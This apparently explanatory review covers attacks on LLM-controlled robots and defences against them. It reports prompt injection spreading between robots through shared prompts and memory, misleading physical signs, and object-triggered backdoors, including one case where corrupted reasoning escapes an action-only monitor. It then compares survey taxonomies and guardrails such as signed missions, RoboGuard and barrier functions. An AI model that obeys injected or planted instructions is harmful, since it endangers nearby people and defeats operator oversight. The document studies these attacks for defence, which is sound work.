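Without an attack, teams of either size finished the task in 2 of 5 runs. The attack spread only from robots earlier in the prompt to robots later in it. The paper attributes this to the model choosing the first robot's action before it reads text from the second. But the model receives all the observations in one prompt before it chooses any action, so this can't be the full reason.

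The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model gives extra work to robots later in the list. In the two-robot tests, the second robot did most of the breaking, whichever robot's observations carried the attack. The paper recommends putting robots that read untrusted text at the end of the list. That would probably protect the other robots, but if the simpler explanation is right, the last robot would still do the damage.

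When the text appeared in the first robot's observations, that robot mostly kept doing its own job while the second robot broke things. A monitor that checks only for harmful actions would therefore flag the second robot and miss the first, where the attack entered.

Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped most of the spread between robots. In a repeat of the first test, the second robot did something harmful in 3 of 5 runs with a shared call and in none with separate calls. The first robot still followed the text in its own observations, so the team completed 50% of the attacker's steps, down from 90%.

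Another attack targeted the memory that the robots shared. False information from the first robot's observations reached this memory in all five runs. In four runs, the second robot's stated reasons for its actions changed to match the false information. In one of those four, it also acted on the false information after finishing its own job. In the other three, its actions looked correct, and only its written reasoning revealed the problem.

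With only five runs per condition, the exact rates are uncertain. The same two-robot test gave 5 of 5 the first time and 3 of 5 the second. A result of 0 of 5 doesn't rule out a substantial true rate, because even a rate of 45% would produce it in about one in 20 sets of five runs. All the tests used one small model in one simulated kitchen. They show that an attack can spread through a shared prompt, but not how often it would in a working fleet.

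### When to believe another robot

Robots with separate planners still have to exchange information. Suppose one warehouse robot sends another a message saying that the main aisle is blocked and to use the staff walkway. Before acting on the message, the second robot needs to establish three things.

The receiver of a message needs to know who sent it, or anyone on the network could pose as a robot. A digital signature can confirm the sender's identity, unless an attacker has taken over the sender.

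The sender also needs permission to make that particular claim. A robot in the aisle may be allowed to report an obstacle there but not to send other robots onto a walkway where people are working. Unitree's cloud and Shark's vacuums both had this kind of fault. The account and the certificates were genuine, but the systems did not check whether the holder was authorized to access the other machine.

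Even an honest robot with the right permissions can be wrong. It may have read a prankster's sign, or its laser scanner may have picked up a false pulse. The remedy is independent evidence, such as a second robot's view of the same aisle. How much a second report adds depends on where it comes from:

P(both wrong) = c × e + (1 − c) × e²

Here e is the chance that one report is wrong, and c is the share of cases in which both reports rely on the same source. If each robot is wrong 10% of the time and they use separate evidence, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If both repeat what the same fixed camera shows, both are wrong in 10% of cases, so the second report adds nothing. If they share a source half the time, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases. In a fleet that decides by majority vote, one misleading sign can therefore lead every robot to vote for the same wrong answer.

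### What a shared building adds

Attacks can spread through teams of software agents in much the same way. *When Prompts Control Robots* warns that any system that combines several sources in one prompt has this problem, and the worm that Nassi and colleagues described could pass between people's assistants with no robot involved. Like robots, software agents need to check one another's identity, permissions and evidence. An attack can spread much faster among software agents, because a message can reach thousands of them in seconds, while a robot has to be in the same building or on the same network.

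Robots that share a space can also affect each other without exchanging messages. A misled robot may leave a pallet with its label facing the aisle, where every passing robot will read it, or park in front of a marker that the others use to locate themselves. Encryption and message filters would not detect either action, because it affects the other robots through their cameras rather than through messages. Software agents can affect each other in a partly similar way through shared documents, but a document system can record who changed a file and restore the earlier version.

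A robot can also destroy things that other robots need. In one of the single-robot tests in the simulated kitchen, the job was to put a plate, a bowl and a mug in the fridge. The robot broke the mug in 19 of 20 attacked runs, each time before trying to put it away. In one set of five runs, it then went back to the job and put away the plate and the bowl, but it could never finish. Another robot with a clean prompt couldn't have finished the job either, because the mug was broken.

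## Frameworks for modelling the whole system

A stranger with a sheet of paper, a supplier with poisoned training data and somebody within Bluetooth range could each make the warehouse robot go to the wrong place. Different specialists study these attacks, often under different names. Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram shows such attacks together for one robot design, and four surveys from 2026 attempt the same for robots in general. The surveys divide the robot differently, so the same attack can fall under a different heading in each, and the heading sometimes affects which defence an owner would try first.

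### Four ways to divide a robot

In January, Huang and colleagues wrote that security research has to move beyond the trustworthiness of "a single, disembodied agent". Their own survey stays fairly close to that agent, because it focuses on the planner, the part of the robot that reasons in language. They sort attacks by method, into jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injections, and leave out attacks on low-level perception and motor control.

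That limit is hard to keep to. The survey's discussion of prompt injection also covers blurred camera images, false LiDAR obstacles and an attacker on the network between a robot vacuum and its cloud model. In one version of the network attack, the model tells the vacuum to stop cleaning and the attacker replaces the message with an order to continue. The planner has reasoned correctly, so this attack does not fit naturally into a scheme centred on the planner.

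Gong and colleagues' *SoK*, from June, models the system as four nested layers. The innermost is the foundation model, their term for any large general-purpose model, including LLMs, VLMs and VLAs. Around it is the embodied system, everything inside one robot from its sensors to its motors. The next layer is the supporting ecosystem of suppliers, networks, cloud services and other robots. The outermost is governance, which covers who is responsible for harm and whether anyone can reconstruct what happened.

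The survey covers 96 papers, chosen from 290 candidates. It assigns each paper to the layer where the risk arises, even if the harm appears elsewhere. A tampered vision-language-action (VLA) model belongs to the model layer, although the result is a wrong movement, and a tampered copy of the SROS2 security package belongs to the ecosystem layer.

Gong and colleagues also split every layer into security and privacy. This lets their classification include attacks that extract data from a robot, such as one that used a robot vacuum's LiDAR as a microphone by measuring the vibrations of nearby objects. The classification's main gap is world models, which they leave out because little research on their security existed.

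Liu and colleagues, in August, chose a much smaller unit, the single trust boundary. They list twelve attack surfaces in five layers:

- **Development:** the model, its training data and its suppliers.
- **Incoming information:** user instructions, context and memory, the physical scene, sensors, and the world state.
- **Decisions:** internal reasoning, task planning, and the action interface, where a decision becomes code, a skill call or a movement code.
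- **Infrastructure:** middleware and networks, and communication between robots.
- **Execution:** direct control of movement, stopping and availability.

The scheme covers only attacks, so it includes an adversarial patch that hides an obstacle from the camera but not glare that hides the same obstacle. None of its twelve surfaces covers responsibility for harm.

The September survey by Feng and colleagues covers faults such as glare as well as attacks. It divides the system by technology into four layers: physical hardware, system software and middleware, algorithms and decisions, and cloud services and data. Because a fault or an attack rarely stays where it began, the survey traces the chain of effects that follows. Fog on a lens and a laser aimed at it, for example, can cause the same collision through the same chain. The survey describes each chain by its entry point, its path, the interface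 where it passes between layers, its physical consequence, and how stealthy or persistent it is.

This survey also covers hardware in the most depth. For example, an attacker who disturbs a chip's supply voltage at the right moment might corrupt a VLA's calculations, so that the robot's movement no longer fits what the camera saw. Feng and colleagues leave out legal and economic questions. They offer three main chains as illustrations and say that a complete classification is still an open problem.

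### The first compromised boundary

Only Liu and colleagues give a detailed procedure for classifying attacks. They describe each attack as a tuple ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, and the procedure identifies B₀, the first trust boundary compromised. M is the mechanism, P is the path (a list of the boundaries that the attack's influence crosses afterwards), and E is the effect.

In one case, someone tapes up a sign that says all bins go to bay 9, and the robot reads it correctly and follows it. B₀ is the physical scene, M is physical prompt injection, P runs through the plan and the drive command, and E is a bin in the wrong bay.

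In the other case, a supplier has planted the backdoor, and a yellow umbrella triggers it, making the robot circle in the aisle. B₀ is the supply chain, M is a backdoor, P runs through the camera image and the movement command, and E is a blocked aisle.

To find B₀, an analyst works through twelve questions, one for each surface, and stops at the first "yes". Did someone write the influence into the model before deployment? Did it arrive through the channel where the current user gives tasks? Did it come from memory, a retrieved document or a tool? Is it real content in the scene that the sensors read correctly? The remaining questions cover, in order, the sensors, the world state, the model's decisions, the network, other robots and the motors.

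The order of the questions can conflict with the rule they are meant to apply. In Dorzhiev's LiDAR test, the false distances came in through the middleware, so a better sensor would not have helped. An analyst who stops at the first "yes" would still name the sensor, because the question about altered sensor data comes before the one about middleware. Liu and colleagues avoid this choice by listing the study under several surfaces, including the sensor and the middleware.

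The rule works better for the sign and the umbrella because each adversary has one obvious entry point. For an attack with several stages, an analyst would do better to ask what the adversary controlled first, regardless of where it appears in the list.

### The same two incidents in four schemes

| Framework | Misleading sign | Backdoor triggered by an object |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Prompt injection | Backdoor |
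| Gong and colleagues | Foundation model | Foundation model or supporting ecosystem |
| Liu and colleagues | Physical scene | Model, data and supply chain |
| Feng and colleagues | Algorithms and decisions | Cloud services and data |

The sign fits Huang and colleagues' definition of prompt injection, although they give no example of a sign when they discuss that method. They can classify the backdoor without knowing what triggers it. One of their examples is TrojanRobot, in which a yellow CD or a blue cube triggers the hidden behaviour.

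Gong and colleagues put *CHAI*, the study of misleading signs shown to drones and cars, in the model layer. The sign is outside the model, so this placement treats the model's reading of the sign as the source of the risk. They put another visual attack, an umbrella with a pattern that lures a tracking drone closer, in the embodied system, although both attackers put an object in front of a camera.

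They classify the backdoor by how it arrived. If the attacker poisoned the demonstrations used to train a VLA, the backdoor belongs to the model layer. TrojanRobot belongs to the ecosystem, because its attacker supplied a tampered vision module that the builder added to the robot. An operator watching the robot circle the aisle could not tell which of the two attacks had happened.

Feng and colleagues treat a malicious poster as a threat to large models, which they place in the layer of algorithms and decisions. In their discussion of attack chains, however, they cover *CHAI* alongside attacks that start from cloud services or high-level task interfaces. A paper sign has no connection with the cloud, but it changes the robot's task, as a false cloud instruction does. They treat the backdoor more simply. Poisoned data enters in the cloud and data layer and alters the model's weights, and the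 backdoor stays inactive until a trigger scene appears, perhaps months later.

### When the heading changes the defence

The disagreement over the sign matters because it affects the choice of defence. Huang and colleagues recommend that defences against prompt injection focus on checking and cleaning inputs. For a sign, this would probably mean a text filter, but a politely worded sign may pass it.

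Most security defences in Gong and colleagues' model layer strengthen the model by training it further or changing its weights. The warehouse's owner rents the model and can't do either. Gong and colleagues also warn that researchers often adapt this layer's prompt injection defences from ones made for chatbots and judge them by the model's text, without testing what a robot does.

Liu and colleagues disagree with Feng and colleagues about where the sign belongs, but the two groups recommend nearly the same safeguards. Liu and colleagues want the robot to track where information came from and limit what that information may change. Feng and colleagues recommend recording the source of each instruction, giving it the least authority it needs, and checking the resulting task before the robot moves. An owner could build all of these safeguards around a rented model.

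The choice of framework matters less for a backdoor triggered by an umbrella. Huang and colleagues recommend checking suppliers and training data. Liu and colleagues also recommend comparing the model with other versions, searching for triggers, and testing whether a backdoor survives further training. Feng and colleagues suggest trials in a simulated copy of the robot and signed updates, though signing would not stop a dishonest supplier.

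Gong and colleagues also describe an ecosystem defence that works during use. A second language model compares each command with the user's original instruction before the robot acts. This could catch the circling regardless of what triggered it, but it adds a considerable delay.

The frameworks place one less familiar kind of backdoor under different headings. Planners often receive a few worked examples in their prompt, and an attacker can poison these without altering the model. Huang and colleagues still call this a backdoor, while Gong and colleagues call it model compromise. Liu and colleagues list it under context and memory first and the supply chain second.

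The finer division is more useful for this attack. Huang and colleagues argue that backdoors compromise the model itself, so defences must act before or during its integration into the robot. But this attack leaves the model's weights clean and puts the poisoned examples in the prompt, so an owner who followed that advice could inspect the weights and find nothing.

An owner also needs to know which defences they can use. Gong et al. and Liu et al. both record how much access to the system each defence requires. For someone renting a model, this can be more useful than knowing the layer.

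### Counting attacks and defences

Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to 15 August 2026, and counted each record under every surface it involves. Their coding table doesn't mark each attack's entry point, but it mostly lists the surfaces in order from training to the motors. The third column below therefore counts attacks by the first surface listed, as a rough guide to where they enter.

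| Attack surface | Attacks involving it | Attacks listing it first | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 13 | 8 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical scene | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 14 | 20 |
| World state | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Task planning | 17 | 0 | 22 |
| Action interfaces | 29 | 0 | 46 |
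| Middleware, networks and services | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Execution control | 5 | 0 | 18 |

The survey describes a "double peak" in attack research because perception and action interfaces each appear in 29 records. The peak at the action interface disappears when only the first surface listed in each record is counted. All 29 action-interface records also list another surface, and 26 of them list the supply chain, the user's instruction or a sensor first. Most of these attacks seem to pass through the action interface on their way to the motors.

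The total for perception also counts some records twice. Eight of the ten records on the physical scene appear under sensors as well, although this scheme treats the two as separate entry points. Sensors, the supply chain and user instructions have almost equal counts as starting points for attacks.

Defences are concentrated near the motors. Of the 61 records, 46 cover action interfaces and 18 cover execution control. Liu and colleagues think engineers prefer to place a last barrier just before the robot moves. Part of the pattern may come from what they counted as a defence, since the list includes tools that only check whether a robot has completed its task. Builders might want those tools even without the threat of attack.

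Middleware has the fewest defences relative to attacks, with two defences and six attacks. Context and memory has only two of each. Liu and colleagues consider that a serious gap, because robots are gaining long-term memories. The shortage may be less severe than it looks, because the collection covers only robots and closely related systems. It would exclude a defence built for an office assistant's memory, even if that defence also worked in a robot.

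The number of papers on an attack does not show how likely it is or how much harm it would do. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the research emphasis on perception and action to the popularity of VLAs and to how easy it is to build tests with numerical scores. A laboratory can run thousands of simulated trials with altered images, but to test a fleet's cloud service it needs its own fleet or the owner's permission.

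Their selection rules also keep the middleware count low. They deliberately left out most conventional robot security, keeping only work on infrastructure closely connected to these systems. Yet the flaws researchers disclosed in Unitree's humanoid, Shark's vacuums and the Vision 60 all involved networks, cloud services or missing permission checks. An owner who set priorities by the number of papers would rank these problems near the bottom.

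Surveys by Liu and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues both found faster growth in research on models and robots than on the ecosystem around them. But Liu and colleagues used the Gong survey as one of their main starting points for finding papers, so the two collections aren't independent and their agreement adds less evidence than it would if they were.

### Hidden steps and untested categories

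Of the 58 attack records, 25 concern VLAs. With these models, an investigator often can't tell whether an attack changed the reasoning, the plan or the choice of action. Liu and colleagues warn that "internal reasoning" could become a catch-all category that no evidence could rule out. Gong and colleagues treat a VLA as covering both planning and movement, and Feng and colleagues put the whole model in one layer. These broader categories avoid doubtful distinctions, but they give an investigator less help in finding the fault.

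The hidden steps obscure the path, P, more than the entry point, B₀. A sign is in the scene whatever happens inside the model. An investigator could establish that the sign caused the wrong movement by removing it and running the same job again, without knowing whether it had changed the goal or only the steering.

Much of the evidence behind the categories comes from simulators. In Liu and colleagues' coding table, fewer than 20 of the 58 attack records list a real robot. The table is not fully reliable, since it lists a real robot for Steinberg and Gal's test of false safety alerts, which used a simulated one.

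Feng and colleagues explain why simulated results may not carry over to real robots. Simulators commonly assume calibrated sensors, fixed delays, simplified contact between objects and a scene that resets after every trial. If a simulated robot hits a shelf and the next trial starts with the shelf intact, a poorly designed score could count the reset as a recovery, even though someone would have to repair the shelf in a real warehouse.

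Tests on real robots help, but Gong and colleagues note that it is unclear whether their results apply to other bodies, sensors and controllers. A laboratory robot also lacks much of a deployed robot's surroundings, such as a maintenance contractor, a customer database and a supplier who changes the software overnight.

The frameworks have a similar weakness, because their categories come mainly from published research. An attack that researchers haven't imagined, or that companies have kept quiet, may not have a category. Sorting also involves judgement. Gong and colleagues had at least two authors review the ambiguous cases and settle them by discussion. A useful further test would be to give the same incident reports to several engineers who didn't help design a framework and see how often they chose the same category.

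### No common scale

All four surveys can help locate an attack on a robot, but they don't measure how much larger the robot's attack surface is than an office assistant's, as counting the categories that apply to each system shows.

| Framework | Office assistant | Robot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: methods | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Gong and colleagues: layers | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Feng and colleagues: layers | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
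| Liu and colleagues: surfaces | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |

Jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection all work against an office assistant, so counting by method shows no growth. The assistant has no counterpart to Gong and colleagues' embodied system or Feng and colleagues' physical layer. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, a robot adds the physical scene, sensors, the world state and execution control. The assistant's count of eight is debatable, because a computed pattern in an email attachment could mislead an assistant that accepts images. Including this would raise the assistant's count to nine and lower the ratio to 1.3.

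The earlier count of inflows in Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram gave a ratio of 2. All these comparisons use the same robot and assistant, so the ratios differ only because some schemes divide the robot-only parts more finely than others.

Weighting each category would be more informative, but the available results don't provide consistent weights. Because studies use different robots, tasks and measures, Gong and colleagues grade effectiveness only as high, medium or low. They give the top grade to 20 of the 25 security risks in their table for the model layer. These grades can't show whether a misleading sign is more dangerous than a poisoned model.

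Liu and colleagues propose a shared test that would cover every kind of attack on the same set of tasks. It would use only tasks that the robot can complete when not under attack, and record each attack's effects on the model's output, the plan, the action and the physical scene. Researchers could then compare an attack that uses a sign with one that uses a false sensor reading on the same robot. To compare the robot with an office assistant, they would also have to decide how to weigh harms such as leaked files against injuries such as a broken wrist.

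## Whether a robot also gives defenders more places to intervene

A robot may give defenders as many new opportunities to stop an attack as it gives attackers to carry one out. When an office assistant's model outputs an instruction to send an email, the program calls the mail service and the message is gone. When the warehouse robot's model outputs an instruction to drive to bay 9, the software still has to turn that instruction into a skill call, a route and a series of wheel speeds, and engineers can put a check at each step. The drive may also take half a minute, which leaves time to stop it. If the checks work, a larger attack surface need not lead to more successful attacks.

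This objection depends on whether a software agent could have the same checks. It also depends on whether a robot's checks fail for different reasons from one another, because five checks in a row add little if one false fact can get past them all.

### Limiting what each source may change

Defenders can intervene earliest by recording where each piece of information came from and what it may change. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine to nurse station 101. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a notice that station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to station 103. A check for physical danger finds nothing wrong, because the route to 103 is clear and the robot would stay within its speed limit, but the operator never authorised that destination.

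The design lets the model propose actions but gives it no authority. Before the job starts, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, limits and expiry time. The operator confirms and digitally signs the mission. Everything that reaches the planner afterwards is labelled with its source.

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
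| Authenticated operator | Create or change the mission |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted position and state software | Update facts such as where the robot is |
| Camera, nearby speech, retrieved documents | Supply observations, but change nothing in the mission |
| Language model | Propose actions |

A separate program compares each proposed action with the signed mission and blocks any action the mission doesn't authorise. In 240 trials, two models received observations that contradicted the mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of its 120. The program blocked all 109 unauthorised actions.

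That perfect score is unsurprising, because a program that compares a destination with a signed list should always be right if the list is correct. In one early run the list was wrong because the mission let the robot return to base without requiring that its battery be low, so the program approved a return that the researchers had meant to forbid. The trials also involved no robot or simulator.

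This barrier makes the robot less flexible. If station 101 really is closed, the robot has to stop and ask for a newly signed mission. A hospital probably has somebody on duty who can sign one, but a delivery robot that meets a road crew may have to wait a long time.

An office assistant could work the same way, with a signed list of people it may email. Labels alone are harder to maintain in either system. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that labels can get lost because models paraphrase and combine their inputs. It adds that distrusting everything derived from outside text would block much useful work. Comparing the final action with a signed list avoids part of this problem. This check suits narrow jobs best, so it may work better for a robot making a delivery to one destination than for an assistant planning a trip, since nobody can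 list in advance every website the assistant may need.

### How RoboGuard writes rules for the scene

The next barrier checks the plan itself. Engineers have long checked robot plans against formal rules, but somebody had to write the rules for a known place. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a checker called RoboGuard that writes them as the robot explores:

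1. Before deployment, a designer supplies general rules and a description of the functions the robot can call. The rules in the tests were to respect privacy, to harm nobody physically and to stay away from hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, its mapping software updates a world model that lists places, objects and the connections between them.
3. A language model separate from the planner receives the rules, the robot's description and the world model, but not the user's request. It reasons through each general rule and writes specific rules for the present scene.
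4. Ordinary software translates the planner's plan into the same notation and steps through it. If the plan breaks a rule, the software substitutes behaviour that satisfies the rules.

The notation is temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time. For a room with a person, a drill and a doorway, the model wrote rules equivalent to these:

G(¬goto(person)) ∧ G(¬inspect(drill)) ∧ G(goto(doorway) → F(¬goto(doorway)))

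G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". The robot must never drive to the person or inspect the drill, and it must leave the doorway if it goes there, so that it doesn't block the exit.

The rule-writing model never receives the user's request, so a cleverly worded one can't influence it directly. The software in step 4 enforces the rules exactly as written, so most of the risk is that the model writes the wrong rules. When the researchers removed the step-by-step reasoning, the model left out the rule about the person and banned the doorway altogether. Across the tests in an office building, removing the reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. The rate reached 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random.

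### What RoboGuard stopped

The researchers put RoboGuard behind a planner that used GPT-4o. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried all 70 in three kinds of simulated map, for 210 tests per type of attack. They changed the objects and places in the maps at random. These are the shares of tests in which an attack succeeded:

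| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Harmful, in a fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful, from an automated jailbreak tool | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same tool, practising on the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the world model | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to RoboGuard's rules | – | 3.8% |
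| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

The planner completed every safe task with and without RoboGuard. The best-informed attacker still succeeded about twice as often as one who had prepared without access to the guarded robot, so the last row best indicates how often a determined attacker would succeed. The 0.1% figure is hard to explain, since a single success in 210 tests would be 0.5%.

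The researchers also ran 35 harmful and ten safe requests on a Jackal, a wheeled robot that built its own map as it drove. The automated tool succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, and the robot completed all the safe tasks. If the tool's true success rate against RoboGuard were 8%, 35 attempts would produce no successes about one time in 20.

One of these runs shows how RoboGuard's protection depends on the map. The request was to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained no people, so RoboGuard had no rule about them and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule and blocked the plan to drive to them. It would not have protected a person the camera missed.

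### An outside test of RoboGuard

RoboGuard did much worse in a test by another team. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, compared it with their own checker, SafeGate, on 230 written commands. SafeGate uses a language model to list possible hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person being served. It matches them to templates based on ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots. A fixed set of rules then approves the command, rejects it or asks for more information.

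| Checker | Safe commands approved | Unsafe commands approved |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP, an earlier rule-based checker | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 12.0% | 0% |

In a household simulator, RoboGuard also approved 28 of 30 hazardous tasks, while SafeGate blocked all 30. Many of the hazards came from missing information, which RoboGuard has no way to request. For example, a command to bring a bottle to a person breaks no rule, but it may be dangerous if nobody knows what is in the bottle.

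These figures are consistent with the earlier ones because the tests measured different things. RoboGuard's designers used openly malicious goals and checked finished plans, while Obi and colleagues used commands with less obvious dangers and judged them before any planning. Obi and colleagues also designed both the benchmark and the checker that performed best on it. SafeGate's trials on a real robot were described without success rates. Still, an owner shouldn't assume that a checker that stops 97% of one set of attacks will stop the same share of dangerous plans in general.

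### Speed, force and safety standards

The motors still have to carry out an approved plan, and engineers can limit their speed and force. These limits apply regardless of why the robot is moving, so a robot that follows a false sign down the wrong aisle has the same speed limit as one on its proper route.

Speed matters a great deal because the energy of a moving robot is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. If the warehouse robot and its load weigh 200 kilograms, they carry 400 joules at 2 metres a second but only 25 at half a metre a second. The slower robot is much less likely to break somebody's leg, but each trip takes four times as long, and the robot will still deliver the bin to the wrong table.

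Safety standards supply some of these limits. According to Feng and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. They place IEC 61508 and ISO 10218 in an older tradition in which engineers try to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. These engineers assign each safety function a required level of reliability.

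Reliability against accidents is a poor measure of resistance to attack. A sensor that fails once in a million readings is very reliable if the failures are random, but an attacker who learns what causes them can trigger them at will. Feng and colleagues read ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, as departing from the old separation of accidents and attacks. Technical reports inform engineers but impose no requirements, so this one can't by itself oblige a robot maker to protect a learned planner.

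### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed limit is wasteful, since a robot can safely go faster in an empty aisle than beside a person. A control barrier function adjusts the limit continuously. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. Before each command u takes effect, software checks that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is how fast h would change under that command, and γ is a positive number the engineer chooses. When h is large, the robot may approach the edge quickly. The permitted speed falls as h shrinks, and at h = 0 the robot may not go any further. If a command breaks the inequality, the software replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

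Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, illustrate this with an object on a straight line whose controller is trying to reach a point behind a wall. The safety line is 2 metres in front of the wall, h is the distance to that line, and γ is 3 per second. Their settings give these speeds towards the wall:

| Distance to the safety line | Speed the controller wants | Highest speed allowed | Actual speed |
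|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.5 m/s | 6 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 1.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0 m | 1.5 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The filter does nothing until the object is 0.6 metres from the line, and then slows it to a stop. It doesn't depend on why the controller commanded a move across the line, so it works equally well against a bad plan, a backdoor or a programming error.

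Real robots can't change speed instantly. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, therefore subtract the braking distance:

h = distance to the line − v² ÷ (2 × maximum braking)

Suppose the warehouse robot is 3 metres from a line, moving at 2 metres a second, and can brake at 1 metre a second per second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so h is 1 and the robot is safe. If a heavy load on a dusty floor halves its braking, it needs 4 metres, so h is really −1 and the robot will cross the line whatever it does. Software that still uses the old braking figure will calculate h as 1. Moon and colleagues propose a second, failsafe boundary for cases where something has already pushed a machine past the first.

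Barrier functions also work with VLAs. Since a VLA often outputs several movements at once, the filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) corrects the whole group. In a demonstration on a real robot, the arm went around a bottle in its way and still finished its task. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes barrier functions as fast to compute and says they change the robot's actions as little as possible. Huang and colleagues report a related approach that estimates all the states a robot could reach after an action and discards the action if any of them is unsafe.

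A safety filter can still interfere with a robot's task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) includes a robot that has to lift a bag without spilling the contents. One filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

### Stops that the planner cannot override

The last barrier is a stop that works whatever the planner does. When SafeGate's monitor detects a broken rule during a job, SafeGate halts the robot and rejects every later action, so a new plan can't restart the robot. Chepuri and Srivastava add that if the checking program crashes, the robot must never fall back on the model's unchecked commands.

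Both of these protections are software, so an attacker who takes over the robot's main computer, as the flaws in Unitree's humanoid allowed, might be able to switch them off. A button or bumper that cuts power to the motors through its own circuit would still work. It would also work if the planner, the checker and the map were all wrong, provided it doesn't rely on the camera that misled them. The drawback is more false stops, which can themselves be dangerous.

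Stopping a robot has some benefits with no equivalent in software, because a physical mistake can be caught while the robot is still moving. Someone can stop a robot halfway to the wrong bay before it arrives, but a company that cancels an office assistant's access to email can't recall messages already sent. This advantage is largest for slow robots, because nobody has time to reach a button when an arm is a few centimetres from someone's hand.

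### When several barriers fail together

Suppose a harmful plan has to get past three checks, each of which misses one such plan in ten. If the checks fail independently, one plan in 1,000 gets through. If a false world state misleads all three in 5% of attacks, and they fail independently in the rest, about 51 in 1,000 get through. A fourth check that uses the same world state would barely reduce that number.

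This is a serious weakness, because nearly every barrier described here relies on the world state. RoboGuard's designers acknowledge that it would write the wrong rules if its world model were badly compromised. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a robot whose software places it in room 101 when it is in room 103, so a correct check approves an action in the wrong room. A barrier function that receives the wrong distance will allow the wrong speed. Liu and colleagues call the result a "safety illusion", in which a perfectly built checker verifies a forged state.

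A second language model may also share the planner's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues warn that this can happen when both use the same model, similar prompts or the same source of facts, and they want researchers to report how independent each defence is. RoboGuard used GPT-4o both as the planner and to write rules. Its protection came from keeping the user's words away from the copy that wrote the rules, which would not help against a flaw in how GPT-4o interprets a map.

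Large models are also slow. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a later system from several of RoboGuard's designers that works out safety rules from camera images. For example, a vision-language model identifies an area closed off by a line of traffic cones. Other software marks the area on a map, and a barrier function keeps the robot out.

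The model took an average of 4.1 seconds per answer, while the robot's controller issued a new command every 0.1 seconds. At 1 metre a second, a robot would travel about 4 metres before the answer arrived. In some simulated failures, the model detected the danger too late. A smaller version of the model took 2.2 seconds but identified unsafe areas correctly in 67% of cases, compared with 85% for the larger version. A different model that reasoned at length took 26.6 seconds and scored 73%.

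Liu and colleagues suggest running simple geometric checks on every command and slower checks by a large model when something looks unusual. CORE's tests on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, support that division. The robot handled 26 of 30 trials correctly, including 13 of the 15 in which its controller was steering it somewhere unsafe. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of those 15. The failures came from misjudging the scene or marking an area in the wrong place, not from the barrier function. However, nobody was attacking the robot in these trials, and an attacker would presumably target the scene judgment and area marking, since they already fail without interference.

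### What an office assistant could copy

Most of these barriers have some counterpart in software.

| Barrier | Office assistant | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Limits by source | Signed list of recipients and tools | Signed list of places, objects and skills |
| Plan check | Check on a series of tool calls | Check on a series of skills, if the plan is readable |
| Limits on each action | Caps on payments or messages | Caps on speed and force |
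| Continuous correction | No close counterpart | Control barrier function |
| Independent stop | Cancelled access, which prevents further actions | Power cut, which can interrupt an action halfway |

The robot's clearest advantages are therefore in the last two rows, close to the motors, where most defence research is already concentrated. These barriers can make a collision less likely or less severe, whichever entry point the attacker uses. They don't prevent harms that involve no unsafe movement, such as delivering a patient's medicine to the wrong room or filming a private office.

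The objection also describes defenses that builders could install, but many robots may have fewer, like the one in Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram. RoboGuard can't check a VLA that produces no readable plan, and its designers say such models need their own guardrails.
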